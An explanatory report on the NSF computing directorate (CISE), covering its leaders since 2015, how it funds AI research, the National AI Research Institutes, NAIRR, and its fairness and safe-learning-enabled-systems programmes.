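# Heads of the NSF computing directorate and their funding of AI research

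## What the head of CISE does and who has held the post

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent US government agency that pays for research and education in science and engineering, mostly through grants to universities. Congress created it in 1950. It had a budget of about $9.06 billion in fiscal year (FY) 2024, and it funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at American colleges and universities, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). A federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the year in which it ends.

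The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), one of NSF's eight directorates, funds research on artificial intelligence (AI), cybersecurity, robotics, networks, software and quantum computing. It also funds supercomputers and data systems that researchers in other sciences use. NSF founded CISE on 1 May 1986, as its current head, Dolinskaya (2026), wrote in a newsletter for the fortieth anniversary.

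Academic computer scientists depend heavily on NSF funding. In *Game Changers*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Kurose (2018) said that NSF provided 83 per cent of federal support for fundamental computer science research at universities. Dilma Da Silva, who ran CISE for half a year from December 2023, put the share at about 80 per cent. She explained in Texas A&M Engineering's *Da Silva assumes key role overseeing computer science research funding at NSF* that other fields may also receive significant money from the Department of Defense, NASA or the Department of Energy.

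The head of CISE has traditionally had the title of assistant director and has usually been a professor on leave for a few years. The letter that opened the search for Jim Kurose's successor (NSF, 2019) described a directorate with about 130 staff and an annual budget of about $960 million. The assistant director was responsible for "planning and implementing programs, priorities, and policy", within limits set by statute and by the National Science Board, NSF's governing body. NSF also wanted someone who could talk to Congress, business leaders and philanthropists. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures later co-funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a CISE programme on the safety of systems with components trained on data.

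Under Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, NSF pages such as *Super Intelligence* now call AI "super intelligence". The order changes the name but not the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). This report still uses "AI".

### From budget request to award

The budget process begins with the President's request, a proposal to Congress for the coming fiscal year that sets no spending by itself. CISE's leaders help to prepare their part of it. NSF listed the "formulation and implementation" of the directorate's $1 billion budget among the duties of Erwin Gianchandani, CISE's deputy head for six years. But the President decides what to request, and the request can go against the directorate's interests. In summer 2025, after the White House had proposed a steep cut to NSF for FY2026, NSF explained to junior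 faculty in a newsletter that the cut would affect programmes only if Congress enacted it. CISE gave them the same advice it would have given a year earlier, which was to keep applying for CAREER grants, NSF's awards for early-career faculty.

Congress then enacts an appropriation, which may differ widely from the request. The head of CISE can only inform and persuade Congress, as Kurose did before the House subcommittee. Once the appropriation is law, NSF draws up its current plan, which divides the money among directorates and programmes. The head of CISE can argue for computing as a member of NSF's senior management team, which also includes the director and the heads of seven other directorates with their own claims on the money.

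The head has the most choice at the next step, the solicitation, which is NSF's public call for proposals. It sets the subject, the size of awards, the deadlines and the review criteria. For example, NSF's current *New funding opportunity* notice for Expeditions in Computing, a CISE programme, offers up to $15 million per project for up to seven years. CISE expects to make two to four awards, for a total of up to $60 million. Preliminary proposals were due on 2 December 2026 and full proposals are due on 27 July 2027, so most or all of the money will probably have to come from FY2028, for which Congress has not yet passed an appropriation. Because CISE can advertise a competition well before it knows its budget, the notice includes the condition "subject to the availability of funds".

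The White House and the NSF director's office have lately taken a larger part in these choices. On 17 August 2026 NSF released 12 calls worth over $1.5 billion across the sciences and tied them to the administration's memorandum on research priorities for FY2028. Three weeks later *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), written by the official performing the director's duties, set a direction for every directorate. NSF is to issue fewer and simpler calls, with separate ones for discovery, moving research into use, infrastructure and training. More researchers will be able to apply for awards of five years or longer. Where NSF directs research towards a goal, it will "specify the objective, never the method". The head of CISE now has to fit any new AI programme to this direction.

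Proposals then go through merit review, in which outside experts assess each one for its intellectual merit (its value to knowledge) and its broader impacts (its value to society). Programme officers, the NSF staff who handle the proposals, use those reviews when making funding decisions. NSF (2026) told computing researchers in a January newsletter that programme officers now have more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs. Stone also plans to experiment with the process, including with "golden tickets", which would let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that a panel seeking consensus might reject. NSF's 2019 description of the assistant director's job doesn't mention choosing between proposals.

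The head therefore influences AI research mainly through the questions CISE puts to researchers and the money it sets aside for them. Kurose told Congress that NSF chose its AI investments by a "bottom-up" philosophy, in which the best ideas come from the research community. That description fits open-ended programmes, where applicants choose their own subjects, better than themed solicitations, where NSF sets the theme and the budget before anyone applies.

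### The heads since 2015

Seven people have led CISE since January 2015, three of them in an acting capacity.

| Head | Title | In charge |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Kurose | Assistant director | January 2015 to September 2019 |
| Erwin Gianchandani | Acting assistant director | Autumn 2019 to early 2020 |
| Margaret Martonosi | Assistant director | 1 February 2020 to December 2023 |
| Dilma Da Silva | Acting assistant director | 11 December 2023 to June 2024 |
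| Greg Hager | Assistant director | 3 June 2024 to 9 May 2025 |
| Ellen Zegura | Acting assistant director | 9 May 2025 to early 2026 |
| Irina Dolinskaya | Directorate head | From January 2026 at the latest |

In their newsletters and testimony, heads of CISE mostly advocate for computing research as a whole. They seldom rank one AI topic above another, so these sources reveal little about the reasoning behind any particular solicitation.

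Kurose, a specialist in computer networks at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had the widest reach in AI policy. In 2018 he also served as assistant director for AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He co-chaired federal subcommittees on AI and machine learning, according to *Jim Kurose*, a profile from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on networking and information technology. In his March 2018 testimony, he said that NSF was investing over $100 million a year in AI research. He listed robustness and "trust and safety" among the open problems of narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. One of his examples was a University of Virginia team working out how to predict whether a classifier, such as a malware detector, would withstand an attacker who alters the input to evade it.

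Kurose mainly argued to Congress that commercial AI builds on older, publicly funded research. He pointed to NSF's support for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to associate behaviour with desired outcomes, and to AlphaGo, the Go program that relied on it. These examples show that the grants came before the products, but not how much later the products would have arrived without them, and a witness asking for continued funding naturally picks successes.

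The search for a successor took most of a year. NSF sent out its letter in February 2019, with Vinton Cerf of Google as chair of the advisory committee, and Martonosi started the following February. Gianchandani, a long-serving deputy, was acting head in the interim. He gave an update to computing researchers in that role on 20 November 2019 (Gianchandani, 2019, *NSF/CISE*) and signed a letter on 12 December that is reproduced in Wright (2019), *Appointment of Dr. Gurdip Singh as Division Director*. He had led the development and launch of the National AI Research Institutes, according to his OECD profile, *Erwin Gianchandani*. The institutes, one of CISE's main AI programmes, are multi-university centres that each work on one AI theme.

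Martonosi came from Princeton, where she researched computer architecture. When she was appointed, she said that the role of computing research in machine learning and other areas "has never been more important to the nation's future" (Martin, 2019, *Margaret Martonosi Named Head of NSF Computer, Information Science Directorate*). NSF made the first institute awards and the first SLES awards during her term. Her last newsletter, NSF's *A Fond Farewell*, mentions AI only in a list with semiconductors and advanced wireless. She wrote more about outreach, including virtual visits to nearly 100 campuses in all 50 states during the pandemic.

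When she became acting head, Da Silva, a Texas A&M professor, had directed one of CISE's divisions since July 2022. She told Texas A&M Engineering that in the new role she would deal far more often with Congress and the rest of the executive branch. She also expected to have to respond quickly to requests from parts of government she had not dealt with before.

Unlike Kurose and Martonosi, Hager had made a career in AI. NSF noted when it selected him that he had worked at Johns Hopkins on computer vision, robotics and the analysis of surgery from video. Even so, his first newsletter, *A Message from CISE Leadership*, was mainly about the advisory committee, broadening participation in computing, and sustainability. AI came up in the notices, chiefly in connection with the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data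 and models.

Less than a year later, Hager made AI central. He wrote in an NSF newsletter of spring 2025 that it had become "intertwined with nearly every aspect of computing" and that AI and quantum technologies remained key priorities. He also stressed how much of CISE's work matched the vision of the new director of the White House science office, so the change of emphasis was probably due in part to the new administration as well as to the technology. He also reported in the newsletter that CISE had lost its advisory committee under an executive order. Hager (2025), in *Farewell Message*, announced his return to Johns Hopkins after eleven months in the post.

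Zegura, who had been directing CISE's networks and systems division, took over as acting head. In July 2025 she announced in an NSF newsletter that Erion Plaku, a co-leader of the institutes programme, would be CISE's senior adviser for AI, and that Dolinskaya would be deputy assistant director. Later that year Zegura wrote that new "living labs" would help make AI reliable and useful to the public. The same message mentioned a "challenging fiscal environment".

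Dolinskaya rose through the permanent staff. She had been deputy director of the computing foundations division since 2023, and had led work on a robotics programme and a research-security pilot for quantum science. In January 2026 she signed the newsletter as directorate head, alongside Zegura as acting assistant director. She told readers in an NSF newsletter that spring that Zegura had since moved to the NSF director's office to work on AI across the agency, and that Da Silva had moved there to work on quantum science. Her reporting on AI was mainly about NAIRR, whose pilot had by then supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

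### Why a career official now runs CISE

NSF uses the term "rotators" for scientists who join it for a few years and then return to their home institutions. Most come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities lend staff to federal agencies. They remain employees of their home institutions, and NSF reimburses most of their pay, according to a summary of a US Government Accountability Office study published by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies. In October 2024, these rotators held six of NSF's eight assistant director posts and 18 of its 36 division director posts.

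The legal difficulty concerned rotators' supervision of federal employees. In July 2022 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for the federal government, clarified what people outside federal employment may do in a federal post. They may lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate employees' performance or discipline or reward them. OPM held that these last acts would violate the US code and create a conflict of interest. NSF's own personnel manual still allowed rotators to supervise career staff.

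NSF began looking for a way to comply in the summer of 2023 and took its ideas to OPM in April 2024. On 30 September 2024, OPM confirmed that NSF could not use non-federal employees as supervisors. Over the next three months, NSF still had four supervisory vacancies open to rotators, two of them newly posted. The NSF Office of Inspector General counted 27 rotators in supervisory posts at the end of October 2024. They supervised 197 of NSF's 2,002 employees directly and another 827 indirectly. In a report of 22 August 2025, the inspector general recommended that NSF end these arrangements promptly, and NSF agreed.

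NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), a staff memorandum dated 9 May 2025, gave the agency 30 days to move rotators out of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of career managers. The rotators would move to new executive-level positions, where they would keep their authority over programmes but no longer supervise federal employees. The memorandum also set a target of 70 temporary staff, down from 368. It was dated Hager's last day, but he had announced his departure without linking it to any such change.

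The outcome was a new post, the directorate head. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*, found that seven people held the post in May 2026 and that the eighth position was vacant. All seven were career officials who had been deputy assistant directors, and their time at NSF ranged from five years to more than twenty. Four directorates or their equivalents still had an assistant director, who shared the leadership with the directorate head where both posts were filled. CISE had a directorate head, Dolinskaya, but no assistant director.

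There is little to dispute in the legal case for appointing a career official, since NSF accepted the inspector general's findings. A career official could also provide more continuity, because they would not have to leave when a university wanted its professor back. Between Kurose's departure and January 2026, acting heads ran CISE for about 18 of the 75 months, and Hager stayed for less than a year. But the change would add less continuity than it seems, because all seven of NSF's deputy assistant directors were already federal employees in October 2024.

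The disadvantage is the loss of working researchers at the top. In 2019 NSF wanted a head with "substantial research contributions" and a thorough knowledge of current problems in computing, because the head has to judge which of them deserve a programme. A commentary on Synapse Social describes rotators as one of NSF's former strengths because they brought expertise to permanent staff, but it is about programme directors, not heads. The loss matters more in a field that moves as fast as AI, and CISE lost its formal advisory committee in the same year. Zegura and Da Silva have new jobs elsewhere in NSF, so the agency keeps some of that experience.

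OPM's ruling did not require NSF to stop appointing professors as heads. It applies only to people who are not federal employees, and the 2019 letter had offered the CISE post as a temporary or permanent federal job or as a loan from another institution. NSF could have hired researchers as federal employees, although it has a limited number of executive posts and their pay is capped, unlike that of borrowed staff. It could also have kept rotators in charge of programmes but not staff, as its own memorandum proposed. Management had aims besides compliance. Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, told the National Science Board in February 2026 that the agency had looked for temporary staff whose skills "would support administration priorities" and had let other appointments lapse. The law explains the change in who supervises staff, but NSF no longer having a visiting scientist at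 the head of CISE was at least partly a choice.

### The reorganisation of December 2025

Dolinskaya also heads a directorate with a different shape. CISE used to have three divisions, for Computing and Communication Foundations, Computer and Network Systems, and Information and Intelligent Systems, along with an Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. AI belonged chiefly to the intelligent systems division, which also covered data management and human-centred computing. On 15 December 2025 NSF announced a restructuring of the whole agency, and CISE replaced its divisions with thematic sections. With the cyberinfrastructure office, which kept its name, there are six units, and NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)* page gives their subjects:

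- Computing and AI Foundations: AI, machine learning, data, algorithms and communications.
- Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems: research that helps intelligent technologies to work safely and reliably around people and in physical and digital settings.
- Human-Centered Computing and Education: the meeting point of people, computing and learning.
- Software and Systems Foundations: new models, technologies and foundations of computing.
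- Center Scale and Testbeds: large centres and facilities for trying out new systems.
- Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure: computing and data infrastructure for all the sciences.

NSF said it wanted to remove layers of management, speed up reviews and awards, and leave more room for new opportunities. Zegura and Dolinskaya assured researchers that they would find familiar programmes "in their logical location". The main difference for AI is that foundational work now has a section with AI in its name, while research on making intelligent systems safe and reliable in use belongs to a separate section.

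## How the National AI Research Institutes are set up and judged

A National AI Research Institute usually gets about $20 million over five years to bring several universities together on one theme. NSF expects it to do foundational research on AI theory and methods that do not depend on any one application. NSF also expects "use-inspired" research, in which a team tries to advance AI by solving a problem in a field such as farming or physics. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), the latest call for new institutes, details the procedure.

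### Choosing the themes

For the 2023 call, NSF chose the themes of astronomy, materials research and "Strengthening AI". Under the astronomy theme, a team could propose anything from cleaning telescope data to an "AI astronomer" with knowledge of the literature. Strengthening AI was much narrower, and applicants had to promise progress towards systems that understand the concepts they work with, change their behaviour when ordinary users correct them, and act in line with human intentions. NSF warned that it would not favour plans that relied mainly on more data and larger models.

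A fixed theme lets NSF direct money to a public need and gives a co-funder something definite to pay for. But a strong team in another field has to wait, possibly for years, for its subject to come up. NSF has issued four calls, in October 2019, August 2020, October 2021 and August 2023. Its programme page still described the August 2023 call in November 2026. No head of CISE since Martonosi has issued a call for new institutes. Hager and Zegura headed CISE when NSF announced the awards of 2024 and 2025, but the new institutes' themes dated from Martonosi's term.

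Themes can also become outdated. Almost two years passed between the 2023 call and the announcement of the materials institute in July 2025, and that institute will probably run until 2030. NSF does require each applicant to explain how it would end projects that no longer fit the institute's goals.

### Recruiting co-funders

Federal agencies observe the review of proposals and may then add money to an institute that suits them, but they made no firm commitment in the 2023 call. The Department of Agriculture, however, has funded five institutes itself.

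Companies promise annual donations in advance. They take no part in merit review, but afterwards NSF may show them the shortlisted proposals with anonymous reviews and ask for their views. NSF makes the final decision. In return for its donations, a company receives a free, non-exclusive licence to inventions and written work from the institutes it helps to fund. It may also offer an institute software, data or visiting researchers, which the institute can refuse. A company cannot join a proposal in a theme it is funding. Applicants under Strengthening AI could refuse money from a particular partner by submitting a one-sentence statement.

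The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, had a larger say in the two astronomy institutes NSF announced in 2024, because its staff and NSF's had to agree on which proposals to recommend. Each institute has two awards, $10 million from NSF and $10 million from the foundation, with separate reporting rules and budgets that may not overlap.

Partners' money has probably made the network larger. For the second round, NSF planned about eight institutes for up to $160 million and ended up with 11 for $220 million. But sponsors are likely to favour themes close to their own work. The licence also prevents an institute with a company sponsor from selling fully exclusive rights to its inventions.

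### From proposal to award

For the first call, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), teams submitted full proposals straight away. By the third, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), they had to send a preliminary proposal first. In the 2023 call, this included a six-page project description. NSF responds with "encourage" or "discourage", but a discouraged team may still submit a full proposal. The extra step can save a weak team from writing a 25-page plan with little chance of success, but it adds several months. An organisation may lead no more than two preliminary proposals, and a senior researcher may appear on only one.

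A panel then judges the full proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts. It also considers how far the institute would advance foundational AI, how well it would use its field of application, and whether it would have a lasting effect beyond its research, for instance by training people. Some teams then meet the reviewers by video in a "reverse site visit" instead of hosting them on campus. A programme officer makes a recommendation to a division director, and a grants officer then commits the money. NSF does not specify a role for the head of CISE in this process.

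The award is a cooperative agreement, which gives NSF a larger role in the work than an ordinary grant would. The institute must hold a planning retreat within 90 days, appoint a managing director in addition to its scientific leader, and set up an external advisory board. NSF reviews the institute every year, sometimes with outside evaluators, and releases the next year's money only if the review is satisfactory and funds are available.

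An announced $20 million is therefore a plan, and agencies can pay it unevenly. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), a status report that Congress requires, shows that the Department of Agriculture paid a farming institute at Washington State University $8 million in FY2023, planned $4 million for FY2024 and requested nothing for FY2025. Across all the institutes, federal agencies invested an estimated $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024.

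### The rounds from 2020 to 2026

Gibson introduced the first seven institutes in *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, and NSF's *Expanding the geography of innovation* (2021) gives their total funding as $140 million. There were no new institutes in 2022. The sums in the table include partners' money, and the head of CISE listed is the person who held the post when NSF announced the awards.

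| Year | Institutes | Themes | Total | Co-funders | Head of CISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 new | Weather and coasts; machine learning; education; molecules; physics; food and farming | $140m | Department of Agriculture | Martonosi |
| 2021 | 11 new | Human-AI interaction; optimisation; research computing; networks; dynamic systems; education; farming | $220m | Departments of Agriculture and Homeland Security; Google, Amazon, Intel, Accenture | Martonosi |
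| 2023 | 7 new | Trustworthy AI; cybersecurity; climate-smart farming and forestry; brain and cognition; decision making; education | $140m | National Institute of Standards and Technology; Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Education and Defense; IBM | Martonosi |
| 2024 | 2 new | Astronomy | $40m | Simons Foundation | Hager |
| 2025 | 2 new, 3 renewed, 1 hub | New: materials; AI assistants. Renewed: machine learning; education; molecules | $100m | Capital One, Intel | Zegura (acting) |
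| 2026 | 2 renewed | Physics; optimisation | About $45m | None named | Dolinskaya |

The programme grew fastest at the start. NSF said that the 2021 awards extended it to 40 states and the District of Columbia. In 2023 NSF announced the seven institutes it had planned, including TRAILS, which focuses on trustworthy AI in law and society. Martonosi said at the time that the awards addressed "national economic and societal priorities".

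For the 2025 round, NSF had expected one new institute for materials and at least two for Strengthening AI. It announced only two new institutes, one led by Cornell on materials and one led by Brown on AI assistants. The rest of the money went to renewals and to a hub at the University of California, Davis, which connects the institutes.

NSF has therefore created 29 institutes, which matches the network total in *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF* (2025) from NSF AIVO, the Davis hub. Higher counts probably treat renewed institutes as new. For example, Granted's *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026* describes "five new institutes" in 2025 and a network of more than 30. One institute has since failed to win renewal, so at most 28 can have continuing support. The number may be lower, because the first terms of the 2021 institutes were due to end in 2026 and the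 table shows only one of their renewals.

### Renewal or closure

The early calls offered five years of funding with no promise of more. NSF later let institutes compete for a second term. *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), a blog post from Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, describes the renewal process. An institute talks to its programme officer in its fourth year and submits a renewal proposal by the end of October in its fifth. Outside experts review the proposal and may also have access to the institute's annual evaluations. A decision takes about six months.

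Four of the five institutes that NSF funded in 2020 have won second terms. Three were renewed in the 2025 round: machine learning at the University of Texas at Austin, classroom AI at the University of Colorado Boulder and molecule design at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The fourth, on physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced its renewal in June 2026. The Department of Agriculture funded the other two 2020 institutes, which are not in NSF's renewal announcements. Granted also reported a $20 million renewal, starting in October 2026, for an optimisation institute at Georgia Tech, although its post wrongly places the institute, which dates from 2021, in the first group.

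A University of Oklahoma team led the fifth NSF institute, AI2ES, which worked on AI for weather, climate and coastal oceans. NSF refused to renew it in 2025 and gave it a year to spend the rest of its original award. Its director, Amy McGovern, said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that the decision "destroys AI2ES". NSF did not explain its reasons. A spokesperson said more awards were possible "subject to appropriations", so money may have been a factor, but the reviewers may also have preferred other proposals.

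Competitive renewal stops an institute from becoming a permanent expense. But a team that is not renewed can lose staff and partnerships it spent five years building, and students who might have joined it have to look elsewhere.

### An example: the institute for AI and physics

The MIT institute is called the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI). It began in 2020 with about $4 million a year and four universities (MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts). Under the renewal it gets $4.98 million a year for five years, or about $24.9 million in total, and Boston University has joined.

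The institute's researchers apply AI to problems in physics and use ideas from physics to improve AI. According to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*, they have developed methods for handling data from the Large Hadron Collider in real time and for modelling how quarks and gluons interact. Others build physical symmetries into neural networks, which then need less data because they do not have to learn the symmetries from examples.

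IAIFI has a director, a deputy director, a managing director and a steering committee drawn from the member universities. It runs a fellowship for recent doctoral graduates and gives each fellow one mentor in physics and one in AI. Eight fellows have completed it, and three now have faculty posts. The institute helped shape an MIT doctoral programme in physics, statistics and data science that has awarded 20 degrees since 2021. IAIFI's 2026 summer school drew nearly 600 applications for about 100 in-person places.

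In its renewal notice, IAIFI counted more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 200 software packages since 2020, a substantial output for a group of its size. The totals don't show how much of this work depended on the institute, and many of its members were established physicists who would have published anyway.

### What evaluations exist

There appears to be no published evaluation of the whole programme's research results, whether by NSF, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the National Academies or independent researchers. The National Science and Technology Council's report is an inventory of 25 institutes with their partners and some of their funding. Its entry for IAIFI repeats Gibson's launch text from four years earlier almost word for word, including the line "They'll explore the synergies between physics concepts and AI".

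NSF examines the quality of an institute's research in its annual reviews and shares accepted annual reports with the co-funders. The public gets a short outcomes report at the end of an award, which the institute's leader writes and NSF posts unchanged.

NSF claims successes in its announcements but does not give the evidence needed to judge them. In 2025 it credited the Texas institute with work behind the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, but did not explain how it had traced the generators to that work. It also said that more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators had benefited from the Colorado institute's tools and lessons, but did not report whether the students learned more.

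NSF could run a better test by comparing the winners' later publications, software and students with those of teams that reached the final stage and narrowly missed an award. It already knows which teams those are. There are few institutes, so the results would be rough, but still more informative than totals from the winners alone.

### A few large centres or many small grants

NSF could make 40 grants of $500,000 for the price of one institute. That would support more independent ideas, and one failure would matter less. McGovern argues that small awards to one or two researchers can't produce the same collaboration. AI2ES had seven universities "and people working together that wouldn't normally work together", she said. Shared fellowships and summer schools would also be hard to run on separate grants. These are good reasons for having some institutes, though most of the testimony comes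 from people the institutes fund.

Coordination takes money and time from research. Each institute needs managers, an advisory board, travel and yearly reviews, and NSF also pays for the Davis hub. Marisa LaFleur, IAIFI's managing director, says the institutes share training resources and management advice, which should avoid some duplication. NSF requires applicants to separate research from education and other activities in their budgets, but its announcements don't include that breakdown, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the overhead is.

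The money is also somewhat concentrated. Four universities lead nine of the 29 institutes: Illinois has three, and Texas at Austin, Georgia Tech and Ohio State have two each. But 24 organisations have led at least one, and many smaller ones take part as partners. At Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, a less research-intensive university that helped to lead AI2ES, the award supported about 50 students, ten of them from a community college. NSF puts its AI investment at over $700 million a year, about ten times what all federal agencies together spent on the institutes in 2024, so the institutes have not crowded out its other AI research.

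The most serious limitation is probably scale. In 2025 NSF and the chipmaker NVIDIA committed $152 million to a single project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, to build open AI models for science. That is more than the funding for the whole 2025 round of institutes. An institute with $4 million a year can't train models on that scale, and NSF did not ask institutes to do so in its 2023 call. An institute can work on theory, new methods and scientific problems that companies have less reason to take up, but it still needs enough computing power to test its ideas.

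### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) addresses that need. NSF leads it through CISE's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, and other agencies and companies help supply the computers, data and models. Researchers receive access to these resources, not money, so NAIRR complements an institute or a grant but does not replace either.

NSF reported in spring 2026 that the pilot had supported research teams and students in all 50 states in its first two years. NSF has been building a more permanent system around the pilot. It selected ten datasets for the pilot in 2025, on subjects from microbes to terrain, and planned an operations centre to connect the partners and guide how researchers get access. The centre could receive up to $35 million over five years, according to Granted's guide.

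In July 2026 NSF funded another set of data projects. One of them, at the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, will link scientific data collections to computing resources that include NAIRR, according to CHTC (2026), a computing centre in the same city. In August NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs to give more researchers and students access to computing power.

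## How research on safe and trustworthy AI is commissioned

To turn a general worry about AI into a research programme, CISE staff have to define the problem precisely enough for reviewers to judge proposals against it and find the money, often with a partner. They did this for fairness in 2019, for trustworthiness in the institutes call of 2021, and for safety in 2023.

### Fair, trustworthy and safe

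"Trustworthy" is the broadest of these terms. In the first call for its Fairness in AI programme, NSF argued that AI would be widely accepted only if developers could show that it was fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. Fairness is therefore one part of trustworthiness. NSF used "fairness" mainly to mean that AI should benefit people of different ages, incomes, education and health, and should not be biased against any of them.

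NSF did not choose a mathematical definition of fairness, because the common ones conflict. Suppose 60 per cent of loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 per cent in another. A lender who could predict this perfectly, and lent only to those who would repay, would approve the two groups at different rates, which violates "statistical parity". To equalise the rates, the lender would have to refuse some applicants who would repay or accept some who would not. In its last call, in 2021, NSF wrote that computer scientists could not choose the measure alone and needed the views of policymakers, business leaders and the justice system, among others.

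In the SLES call, "safe" means that a system does not behave in undesirable ways once it is in use. The call covers crashes and wrong predictions, as well as less obvious failures such as unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data or "competently achieving unintended objectives". A lending system could meet a safety specification and still be unfair if the specification ignored how the system treated different groups.

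### Fairness in AI, with Amazon

As evidence of the problem, NSF cited a 2017 forum of the National Academies and the Royal Society and a 2018 workshop led by the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers. Kurose, who headed CISE at the launch, said in Amazon's announcement that the programme would support AI with "transparency, fairness, and accountability" designed in from the beginning.

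Henry Kautz, the NSF division director in charge, explained in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that NSF and Amazon each planned to provide about $10 million over three years. The 2019 call offered $750,000 to $1.25 million per project, with full proposals due on 25 June. By 2021 NSF had lowered the range to $600,000 to $1 million to fund 10 to 12 projects instead of six to nine. A computer scientist had to lead each project, and applicants had to explain how they would try out their ideas in real systems and measure the results.

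NSF announced awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The 2022 round gave up to $9.5 million to 13 projects, according to NSF. The projects included a Bowling Green State University study of risk scores in juvenile justice and work at the University of Illinois on speech recognition for a wider range of speakers. Grant totals from NSF's award database are too low because the database leaves out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

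Amazon had no part in choosing the winners, but it got a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to their inventions. Researchers also had to release their code under permissive licences such as Apache, which let any company use it in closed products. They could not use the GPL, which does not allow this.

### The TRAILS institute

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) came out of the third call for AI institutes, which included trustworthy AI as a theme. NSF announced it in May 2023, with the usual $20 million over five years coming from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell as partners.

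NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risk lists safety and fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with security, privacy, reliability and others. TRAILS emphasizes the social side of trustworthy AI. It aims to involve the people AI affects, especially those with little say in technology, in designing and governing it. NSF committed about as much money to this one team as it and Amazon had planned for three rounds of smaller fairness projects. This gave the team time to work with communities, but left fewer independent attempts at the problem.

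### What the SLES call required

NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on 27 February 2023, when Martonosi was head of CISE. Michael Littman, who directed the intelligent systems division, told Federal News Network that engineers know how to keep bridges and aircraft safe as they age. NSF wanted the same for software that keeps changing as it takes in new data.

The call's central demand was for "end-to-end" safety. Most researchers take this to mean a guarantee about a whole system and not just its trained part. A car's vision network may spot nearly every pedestrian, for example, but whether the car is safe also depends on its speed, its brakes and what it does when the network is unsure. NSF left some room for interpretation, but rejected without review any proposal that lacked one of these parts:

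- Components: what the parts of the system are, and why they suit it.
- Rationale: a plain-language account of what safety means for the system and why it matters there. The underlying definition could be mathematical or based on tests, but had to be precise.
- Safety plan: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and an at least partly automated way to establish how far it is.
- Validation: rigorous tests of that method through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

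NSF accepted that it may be impossible to prove a system safe for every possible input. Applicants could instead test systems on data generated systematically from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions. They could also propose ways to monitor a system in use, or to inspect a trained model's internal logic for behaviour that testing from the outside would miss.

SLES excluded research that improved accuracy and made systems safer only as a side effect. It also excluded defence against deliberate attackers, perhaps because NSF already had a cybersecurity programme, which *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists separately from SLES. But accidents and attacks are hard to separate for a chatbot, whose users may try to persuade it to ignore its restrictions.

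NSF offered two classes of award. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Synergy projects could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over four years, and had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF planned up to five foundation and four synergy awards for each of two deadlines, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. If NSF made all nine awards at the maximum amount, each round would cost $10 million, for a total of $20 million.

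Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. The other partner named in the call, the foundation Good Ventures, has traditionally funded most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, so the $5 million is probably the two donors' joint contribution.

### The awards

The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each, according to NSF. Eight of them concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other forms of autonomous control. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for instance, set out to find rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, and then to correct the software. A ninth project, at Wisconsin, was about detecting data unlike any in a model's training set. The other two dealt with generative AI. A Harvard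 team proposed checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, with mathematical assurances that the systems would behave as intended. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Illinois planned ways to verify and enforce limits on systems that produce their output step by step, as language models do.

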